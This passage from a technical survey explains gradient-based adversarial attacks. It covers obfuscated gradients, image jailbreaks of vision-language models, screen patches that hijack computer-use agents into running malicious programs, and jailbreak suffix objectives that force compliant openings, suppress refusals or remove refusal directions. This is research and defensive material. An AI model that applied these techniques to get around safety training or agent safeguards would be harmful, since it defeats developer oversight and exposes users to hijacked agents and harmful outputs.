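xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The last term is momentum. The step size η starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves η if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if η was not cut at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. The training counterpart is momentum with learning-rate decay, although the schedules described earlier for language models are fixed in advance. An attacker can adjust the step size according to changes in the loss because those changes contain no minibatch noise.

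Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and ran all four on more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had, and for 13 models the gap exceeded 10%. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger on average than well-tuned PGD with momentum, reducing accuracy to 54.0% rather than 54.8%. PGD is therefore close to the best gradient attack on a typical model, as Mądry and colleagues conjectured, but it can make particular defences look much more robust than they are.

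### The norm as a rule and the norm as a choice

A single step uses the same mathematics in training and attack, but the norm has a different role. In an attack, the norm is part of the problem definition and determines which changes are allowed. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by ε exactly reaches an infinity-norm limit of ε, but the Euclidean length of that change is 388ε, so the same image may count as a successful attack under one norm and exceed the limit under another. In training, developers don't judge the finished weights by the norm behind the optimiser. They choose between Adam and Muon by which trains the better model for the money.

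The norm in training also limits the size of each step, whereas the attacker's ball limits the total distance from the starting image. Over many steps, the weights can therefore move far from where they started. The closest equivalent to the ball in training is Muon with weight decay, which bounds the spectral norm of the weights.

Attackers have some choice in how they take each step. PGD normally takes the steepest step under the norm that limits the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner penalise Euclidean distance but use Adam, which rescales each coordinate and so generally doesn't take the steepest Euclidean step.

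The ball is only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. An attacker can drop this constraint if they have no reason to hide the change, as is often the case in jailbreaks, where the person who supplies the image also wants the forbidden answer.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A gradient attack may find nothing because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because the gradient is useless. The second case is easy to produce with the logistic model from the first section. Multiplying its weights by 100, to (200, −100), leaves every decision unchanged, so the altered input (0.5, 1.5) still flips the label. On the original input (1, 1), however, z is now 100, and p is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The error term p − y is then zero, which makes the input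 gradient zero, so PGD started there would never move.

Croce and Hein found this effect in a published defence for small colour images. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD made little progress. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made the attack work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design deprives attackers of a useful gradient. They describe three causes and a remedy for each:

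- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs the filter normally in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the filter barely changes the image, the identity function will do.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence transforms the image at random, so any one gradient is misleading. The attacker averages gradients over many random transformations.
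- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of a new variable for which the loop has nothing left to do, and differentiates with respect to that variable.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

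A defence may be obfuscating gradients if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack without gradient access beats one that has it, or an attack with an unlimited budget fails. Researchers came to treat checking for these signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences with obfuscated gradients show none of the signs. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only the limits of that particular attack.

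### Images as a way into language models

Many chat models accept images as well as text. In a typical open model, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small projection network converts these into vectors of the same size as token embeddings. The language model then reads them alongside the text. Each stage is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate from the model's reply to the pixels and never has to choose a token. (A later section covers attacks that optimise text embeddings directly.)

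In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared the two routes. They first tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. When the attacker controlled 30 tokens, neither attack produced the chosen toxic words in more than 8% of cases.

To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on the older model GPT-2 where brute force had already found a working prompt. ARCA solved 11% of these and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31% and GBDA 10%. The failures on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence of robustness because, as with obfuscated gradients, an attack can fail even when an adversarial input exists.

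The image attack started from random pixels and ran PGD for at most 500 steps to raise the probability that the reply began with a chosen harmful phrase. It succeeded in 100% of cases on all four models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The limit on the size of the changes was too loose to constrain the attack, but the changes were still small, with an average Euclidean length between 0.86 and 3.91. The success rule was lenient, because it counted any reply that contained the target words. In the text experiments, Vicuna sometimes produced the phrase and then added that it was kidding. Still, the image attack did so much better than the text attacks that the researchers conjectured a better text attack would also succeed.

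Later work showed that one image can work for many requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised single images against a set of harmful requests. The optimisation always succeeded on the attacked model within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had undergone safety training. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, reached success rates of up to 93% with one synthetic image on the SafeBench set of harmful requests.

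Some attacks don't need the model's gradients. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a search that uses only the model's outputs. The search did worse than a gradient attack at small perturbation budgets, but at a budget of 64/255 it did about 15 points better in two categories of harm. It took 10 to 30 hours, depending on the model.

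### How well the images transfer

Jailbreak images have mostly failed against models that the attacker did not optimise them on. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer, even between models with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image that worked on all eight models in a group failed on every model outside that group.

In these experiments, attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on some extra data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Optimising an image against eight close relatives of a target together gave nearly full success on most targets, but an attacker rarely has access to eight close relatives of a commercial model.

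*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why attacks on the input can transfer between networks when attacks on internal vectors do not. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the internal vectors of one are a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the shared input affects both equally. But if a change to one network's internal vectors, made in the direction that most affects its output, is applied to the other network, its effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and its rotated copy. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, this cosine has an average size of about 0.012 and is as likely to be negative as positive.

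Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts on a language model like a change to its internal vectors, whereas text is input that all models share. To support this, they optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models. Some suffixes succeeded up to 100% of the time on models outside the pair, although others failed completely. The analogy is imperfect, because all these models also receive the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues also found that image attacks do transfer between models whose internal vectors are sufficiently aligned.

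Adversarial images transfer much better when the attacker only wants the model to describe the wrong object. The attacker adjusts a source image until several open vision encoders represent it much as they represent a target image. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) notes that this usually takes hundreds of steps through every encoder. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants.

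The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on average 66.7% of the time across five commercial models (three from the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), with 1,000 image pairs tested on each. The strongest earlier method averaged 45.2% on the same test. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so a newer version is not always harder to fool.

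These rates depend on how closely the response must match the target. Under a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded in only 3.3% to 15% of cases on commercial models. Some newer models are also harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), altered image-text pairs fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5 Mini and 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

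These results are compatible with the jailbreak failures. To change a description, the attacker only has to make one image's encoding resemble another's, and encoders trained on similar pictures probably recognise an elephant by similar features. A jailbreak must also make the language model give a detailed answer to a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

### Images that hijack agents

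An agent that operates a computer sees the screen through screenshots, so anyone who can put a picture on the screen can supply part of its input. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) built image patches that can be placed in a desktop background or a social media post. They ran PGD on the patches to raise the probability that the agent's model writes out a chosen malicious program, which the agent then executes.

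The agent's software complicates the gradient calculation. The attacker controls only a patch of the screen, and pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the method rounds them after each step. Before the model sees the screenshot, a non-differentiable parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and text. The researchers ran the parser once, optimised the patch on the annotated screenshot, and required that the altered patch leave the boxes unchanged. They replaced the resizing of the screenshot with a differentiable approximation, much as Athalye and colleagues did with image filters.

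The patches worked with user requests and screen layouts that the researchers had not optimised for, and hijacked agents during ordinary tasks. The researchers needed the weights of the agent's model to make them, so an agent built on a closed model would be a harder target. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes pixel-level attacks as realistic against software agents that receive image files, but less feasible against robots, which see through a camera.

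## The loss an adversarial prompt is built to minimise

An attacker who works with text usually leaves the request x as it is and appends a suffix s, a string of tokens found by search. To make the model reply with a chosen target y, the attacker minimises the token-forcing loss:

L(s) = −ln p(y | x, s) = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) paired this loss with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps. Most later attacks start from this loss and search.

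### The training loss with the prompt set free

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on requests paired with good answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write its objective as

min over θ of the average of −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the training pairs (x, y)

The attacker minimises the same cross-entropy as the developer, but varies part of the prompt instead of the weights θ, which stay frozen. Pretraining also uses this sum, but over every token of a document instead of only the answer. Like training, the attack in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) averages the loss over a set of examples, in this case requests, to find one suffix for all of them.

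Take the harmless target "Tea is ready", and count each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "Tea" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, "is" 0.8 after "Tea", and "ready" 0.9 after "Tea is". The loss is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02

The probability of the whole phrase is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −ln 0.36 is also 1.02. A developer training on this example would compute the same loss, but would backpropagate it to the weights rather than to the one-hot vectors of the suffix, as the attacker does.

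Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens correctly, which researchers call teacher forcing. This assumption lets one forward pass compute every term, but it can mislead an attacker. If the three probabilities were 0.4, 1 and 1, the loss would be lower, at 0.92. But if another token had the remaining 0.6 probability at the first position, a system that always picks the likeliest token would write that one and never reach the target. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) therefore uses a loss that adds a large constant for every target token after the model's output first departs from the target.

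### Why attackers target an affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the answer, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They give two reasons for not targeting a complete forbidden answer. Many other answers would serve just as well, and some may be more likely under the model. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. The restatement matters because without it a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

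The choice rests on three premises:

1. A suffix can make the opening likely.
2. The rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening.
3. One form of target suits many requests.

An adversarial prompt can often make the target opening likely. Zou and colleagues made Vicuna reproduce a chosen string exactly in 88 of 100 cases. But success depends on the model and how it normally phrases things. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix* that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, often starts its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When they dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

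Qi and colleagues found good evidence that, in some models, a harmful answer follows once the reply begins as if to comply. They compared chat models with versions without safety training, and the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. They then wrote the start of a harmful answer into Llama 2's reply and let the model continue. It went on to give harmful content in 42% of cases when they supplied five tokens, and in 57% when they supplied 40. Conversely, a Llama 2 model without safety training answered 69% of harmful requests, but only 2% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

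Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers do not start to comply and then refuse halfway through, so the model is not trained to refuse once it has started to comply.

But a compliant opening often leads nowhere. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual target and a 20-token suffix on four models, and sorted the results by outcome:

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete answer | Unfaithful answer |
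|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

An incomplete answer may stop after the opening sentence. An unfaithful one is off topic, vague or unrealistic; one reply to a request about a weapon gave gardening tips. Gemma 2 almost never refused outright, yet it resisted attacks about as well as Llama 2. Lower losses reduced direct refusals, but the other two kinds of failure, incomplete and unfaithful answers, increased, and more than 80% of attacks failed whatever the final loss.

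To rule out a weak search as the explanation, Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target opening directly into the reply, which makes the loss zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but success was not much higher than under GCG. This looks worse for the premise than the 42% that Qi and colleagues measured, perhaps because Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a real answer, while Zhu and colleagues supplied only "Sure, here is" and a restated request. Zhu and colleagues also used a stricter judge.

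An affirmative opening is neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to comply. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GCG replies that begin with the target and then continue with "However" and a refusal. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports that models sometimes refused in their first sentences and then gave the answer anyway.

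Developers can also weaken the premise on purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. Starting the model's reply with five harmful tokens then led to a harmful answer in 3% of cases instead of 42%. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell less, from 37% to 18%. This may be because a suffix stays in the prompt for the whole reply, so it may influence more than the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, and proposes training a model to assess the request before answering.

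A template for the opening of the model's reply is easy to fill in for any request, but the best opening varies with both the request and the model. Zhu and colleagues generated many candidate openings with "uncensored" models, which are typically safety-trained models that someone has fine-tuned to stop refusing. They kept openings that already had a fairly high probability under the attacked model and usually led to a full answer when written into its reply. With a 20-token suffix, a single opening chosen this way raised GCG's success rate from 13% to 55% on Llama 3 and from 11% to 42% on Gemma 2, but only from 13% to 24% on Llama 2. They used their own judge both to choose the openings and to score the attacks, though scores from three other judges also improved.

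### Penalising refusals

A model may open its reply as asked and then refuse. To discourage this, *Don't Say No* (2024) adds an "unlikelihood" term to the loss for phrases on a list of common refusals. For a phrase with probability q, such a term is −ln(1 − q). It equals 2.30 at q = 0.9 and 0.11 at q = 0.1, so it has little effect once refusals are rare.

*TAO-Attack* penalises a refusal r that comes after the target opening y:

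L(s) = −ln p(y | x, s) + α ln p(r | x, s, y)

The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the refusal's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, so the search keeps lowering the probability of refusals that are already unlikely. Once the reply opens as intended, the attack replaces r with whatever the model currently writes next. This lets the attacker steer away from an unsuccessful answer without knowing what a successful one would look like.

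On Llama 2, this attack succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG. The improvement cannot be attributed to the loss alone, because the attack also changes how the search picks tokens. An earlier GCG variant with reworded targets also reached 100%, so the test was too easy to show which of these two attacks is stronger.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that the best of 50 ordinary GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request on Llama 2, worked on 92% of all the harmful requests tested. The researchers suspected that some suffixes disable refusal more generally, because a suffix that only forced one particular sentence should not work on so many requests. They added a loss term aimed directly at the model's refusal mechanism, and attack success on Llama 3 rose from 2% to over 56%.

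### Targeting activations and attention

The loss does not have to mention any output text. It can instead depend on the model's internal vectors, called activations. Researchers estimate a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, kept GCG's search but minimised

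(h · d)², averaged over all layers and token positions

where h is an activation and d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The loss is zero when no activation has any component along d.

Whether this worked depends on the measure of success. After 200 steps on Llama 2, 91% of replies contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG. But the judge from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, classified only 1% of the replies as harmful, compared with 0% for GCG. Even with no suffix, 39% of replies contained no stock refusal phrase, and the judge classified none as harmful.

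The direction does matter. When Cakar and colleagues removed it from the model's activations, the HarmBench rate rose to 62%. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the strongest suffix-related factor in whether a suffix transferred was how far it shifted activations away from this direction. The suffixes in the activation experiment apparently moved the model enough to avoid the usual phrases, but not enough to get real answers. A longer search might have done better, since 200 steps were too few for GCG as well.

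Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, noticed that the model's attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate during a GCG run, while its attention to the request and to the developer's instructions tended to fall. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the average attention to the suffix from the token-forcing loss. Success rose on all seven models they tested, from 64.3% to 70.6% on average with GPT-4 as judge. A check for refusal phrases gave higher figures, 74.1% and 78.0%, partly because it missed replies that refused late.

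### Scoring whole answers

All these losses are stand-ins for what the attacker wants, which is a high probability that the model really complies. Geisler and colleagues optimise that directly. Their attack samples answers, has a judge model give each a score R(y) between 0 and 1, and looks for

max over s of the average of R(y) over answers y sampled from p(y | x, s)

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities that an answer is harmful, this average is the probability of getting a harmful answer.

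Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same form. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, sample answers from the language model, and adjust its weights to raise the average reward. In both cases the sampling step has no derivative, and the REINFORCE formula gets around this:

∇ average of R(y) = average of R(y) ∇ ln p(y | x, s)

RLHF takes the gradient with respect to the weights, while the attack takes it with respect to the suffix. RLHF also averages over many prompts and usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The attack needs no such penalty because it does not change the weights.

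Geisler and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average score of the other answers from each answer's score, a technique that has also done well in RLHF. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. The update lowers the token-forcing loss for the successful answer and raises it, a third as strongly, for each of the others. The ordinary affirmative loss is a special case in which the only "sample" is always the fixed opening, with a score of 1.

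This attack is hard to start because if every sampled answer is a refusal, every score is close to zero and the gradient carries almost no information. The same lack of exploration leaves safety training shallow. Qi and colleagues note that a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening during RLHF, so the training can hardly penalise what would come after one.

Geisler and colleagues work around this problem by choosing up to four of the answers themselves: the affirmative opening, a random sample, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. On Llama 3, adding only a random sample to the affirmative opening did not help. Adding the harmful answer raised the attack's success rate to 56%, and adding the model's most likely answer raised it to 73%.

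In *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove how this objective relates to token forcing. The gradient of the logarithm of the average score equals the average gradient of ln p(y | x, s) when y is drawn from a reweighted distribution π proportional to p(y | x, s) × R(y).

As a harmless example, suppose the judge scores how much an answer reads like a poem. Prose has a probability of 0.90 and scores 0, loose verse has 0.08 and scores 0.5, and a proper poem has 0.02 and scores 1. The average score is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so π gives the verse a probability of ⅔ and the poem ⅓. The best update is therefore token forcing with the verse as the target two times out of three, even though the poem scores higher, because the model is more likely to produce the verse. The targets change as the suffix improves.

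The theorem does not make good targets easier to find. In this example, four ordinary samples would all be prose 66% of the time. Xu, Wang and colleagues instead build targets by inserting the desired action into outputs the model has already produced. Their attack succeeded in 75% of tests on Llama 3.1 acting as an agent, 13 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method.

With GCG's search, Geisler and colleagues' objective beat the affirmative one on all five models they tested:

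| Model | Affirmative loss | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the results, so the attack could have exploited the judge's mistakes. The researchers found no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. They also ran a version based on projected gradient descent that used a different judge during the search. It still improved on every model, although only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

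They also attacked Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts producing harmful content. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The paper's headline figure of 50% applies only to requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. For those requests, they reused the answers from the successful attacks as starting targets.

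### The same search with a harmless goal

GCG's search would look for a suffix that produces "Tea is ready" in exactly the way it looks for one that produces a forbidden answer. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, shows this with one algorithm and two goals. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Akar built one that makes models answer in German and another that suppresses refusals. He then left GCG's search unchanged and replaced its loss with

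L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

where a(x, s) is an activation with the suffix in the prompt, t is the activation that the steering vector would have produced without the suffix, and the sum runs over four layers and the few formatting tokens just before the reply.

With the German vector, the search found suffixes that made Gemma 2 2B answer 87% of 30 English prompts in German, close to the 90% from adding the vector itself. Ordinary GCG, with a German sentence as its target, managed 37%, though Akar tried only one sentence. Using the refusal vector to compute t, with no other change, turned the same search into a jailbreak, but it worked less often. It succeeded on 27% of 22 harmful requests by HarmBench's judge, compared with 14% for ordinary GCG. On another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, it did worse than ordinary GCG, at 41% against 50%.

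Akar also ran the process in reverse, using the suffixes to make a new steering vector. He measured how each German suffix changed Gemma's activations and averaged the changes over the 30 prompts. At double strength and with no suffix in the prompt, the vector produced German answers 80% of the time.

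## Replacing discrete tokens with continuous variables

GCG changes a prompt one whole token at a time. Several researchers have tried to adjust every position in the prompt at once, as PGD does with the pixels of an image. But the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a gradient step moves a token's vector off its point with practically no chance of landing exactly on another. After a short step, the nearest token is still the one the vector started from.

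Converting optimised embeddings back into tokens can undo the optimisation entirely. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) used Adam to adjust the embeddings of a harmful request so that four small chat models would answer it. When they replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest token, they got the original request back unchanged on all four models.

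The one-hot form of the embedding lookup, introduced in the first section, makes the choice of token itself continuous. Let x be the one-hot row for one position in the prompt, and let Eⱼ be the embedding of token j, which is row j of the embedding table E. The model receives

e = xE = Σⱼ xⱼEⱼ

The formula also works for values of xⱼ other than 0 and 1, so an optimiser can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Attackers usually require the entries of x to be non-negative and sum to one, which makes x a probability distribution over the vocabulary and e a weighted average of embeddings. The possible values of x then form a shape called the probability simplex, and each corner corresponds to a real token.

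An optimiser can leave the vectors continuous, which gives a soft prompt. It can project them, replacing each with the nearest token embedding. Or it can use a continuous relaxation, optimising x over the simplex and pushing it towards a corner.

### A low loss between two tokens

Suppose a suffix has one position and embeddings are single numbers. Token A has embedding 0 and token B has embedding 1. For the target "Tea is ready", let the loss at embedding v be

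L(v) = 0.1 + 10(v − 0.4)²

| Input | v | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1.7 | 18% |
| B alone | 1 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 60% A and 40% B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |

Gradient descent on the weights stops at a mixture of 0.6 token A and 0.4 another token, where the derivative is zero. Replacing the mixture with A, the heavier token, lowers the probability of the target from 90% to 18%. The model processes the mixture as a single vector that no text could have produced, so its loss is not the average of the two tokens' losses, which would be 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 3.7 = 2.5 for a token drawn at random with these weights.

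A token C with embedding 0.3 would have a loss of only 0.2, but an optimiser that has reached the 60/40 mixture would have no gradient to lead it to C. The result also depends on the rounding rule, because choosing the token with the largest weight would still give A, while choosing the token with the nearest embedding would give C.

*JANUS* (2026), which describes an attack on image generators, shows that rounding can worsen the objective by at most the distance to the nearest real token times the objective's steepest slope. In the example, the slope between 0 and 0.4 never exceeds 8, so rounding to A can add at most 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 to the loss, and it actually adds 1.6. The bound is probably too loose to be very useful for a large model, but it explains why most relaxation methods are designed to get close to a real token before rounding.

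### Soft prompts

Prompt tuning is a training method that never rounds. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a matrix P of trainable vectors in front of the embedded input X and updated nothing else:

P ← P − η∇L([P; X], y), with the gradient taken with respect to P

The prompt-tuning experiments used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, batches of 32 examples and 30,000 steps of Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. Prompt tuning combines the two problems from the first section, since it varies part of the input but averages the loss over a dataset. On the largest version of Google's T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, tuning a prompt of 100 vectors did as well on a set of language tasks as fine-tuning every weight. On smaller models, it did worse than fine-tuning.

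A soft prompt is hard to interpret. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that, for any piece of text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens are that text and which performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt. If so, one cannot tell what a soft prompt does from its nearest tokens. Li and colleagues' attack is an example, because its vectors project to a request that the model would normally refuse.

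### Projection with a continuous copy

One way to stay with real tokens is to project after every step. In the example with only A and B, the slope at A is −8, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves v from 0 to 0.08. Projection then returns v to 0, so the search never leaves A.

PEZ, the method of Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids this by keeping a continuous copy P that it never overwrites with the projection:

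P′ = Proj(P)

P ← P − η∇L(P′)

PEZ computes the gradient at the real tokens P′ but applies each step to P, where the steps accumulate. In the example, v rises by 0.08 per step and reaches 0.56 after seven steps, when B becomes the nearest token. The slope at B is 12, so the next step takes v back to 0.44, where A is nearest again. The search keeps switching between the two, but every loss it computes is for a real prompt. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) therefore runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt found.

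Wen and colleagues ran PEZ with AdamW. They took the idea of a continuous copy from the training of networks with binary weights, where the optimiser computes gradients at the rounded weights but applies them to the unrounded ones.

Their main test was a harmless one, finding eight tokens that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. A separate model, CLIP, guided the search by scoring how well the text matched the picture. On web images, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.71 for a captioning tool that used up to 77 tokens. A soft prompt with eight vectors reached only 0.41, although the generator used the same text encoder as the CLIP model that guided the search. The extra freedom of continuous vectors seems to have let the optimiser raise the CLIP score without capturing the picture.

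### Distributions over tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, which gives each position a row of logits θ and tries to minimise the average loss of text sampled from softmax(θ). In the example with A and B, this average is 2.5 for the 60/40 mixture and falls to its minimum of 1.7 when all the weight is on A, so the objective favours a real token over a mixture.

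Sampling has no derivative, however, so GBDA replaces each sample with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax:

x̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here gⱼ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, chosen because the token with the largest θⱼ + gⱼ is then an exact sample from softmax(θ). A lower temperature T brings x̃ closer to a single token. If the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the 60/40 distribution produces a 43/57 mixture at T = 1 and a 5/95 mixture at T = 0.1. Adam then updates θ using the average loss over a batch of these mixtures. A low loss on mixtures doesn't guarantee that sampled text will fool the model, so GBDA finishes by drawing real samples until one does.

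This worked well on classifiers, cutting the accuracy of one news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. But Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) report in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that GBDA and PEZ both had negligible success at jailbreaking safety-trained chat models. They point out that a low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot but does not concentrate the underlying distribution on one token. The approach is still in use, and Cakar and colleagues built a version of GCG on the Gumbel-softmax to make it faster.

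**PGD on the simplex.** Geisler and colleagues drop the logits and optimise the weights x directly. Each update takes a gradient step and then applies two projections:

x ← Π_entropy(Π_simplex(x − η∇L))

The simplex projection subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero. The amount is whatever makes the final entries sum to one. For example, the projection turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), which removes the third token from the mixture.

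The entropy projection limits how mixed the distribution can be, as measured by 1 − Σxⱼ², which is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for a 60/40 mixture. A limit of 0.32 changes the 60/40 mixture to 80/20. This raises the loss in the example from 0.1 to 0.5, but rounding to a single token then changes the mixture less. After every update, the attack picks the token with the most weight at each position, computes the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far.

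The optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate that repeatedly decays and restarts. In their later work on REINFORCE, Geisler and colleagues clip each token's gradient so that very large gradients do not distort Adam's moving averages. They also check whether the chosen tokens change when they are written out as text and tokenised again. The tokens "te" and "a", for example, might become the single token "tea".

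With 60 seconds of computation per request on Vicuna, simplex PGD succeeded in 87% of cases, GCG in 83% and GBDA in 40%. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Removing the entropy projection raised the average loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, so most of the gain over GBDA came from optimising the weights directly. Simplex PGD narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around 10, but it sometimes ran for many steps without finding better text.

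**Exponentiated gradient descent.** Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of adding to them:

xⱼ ← xⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ)/z

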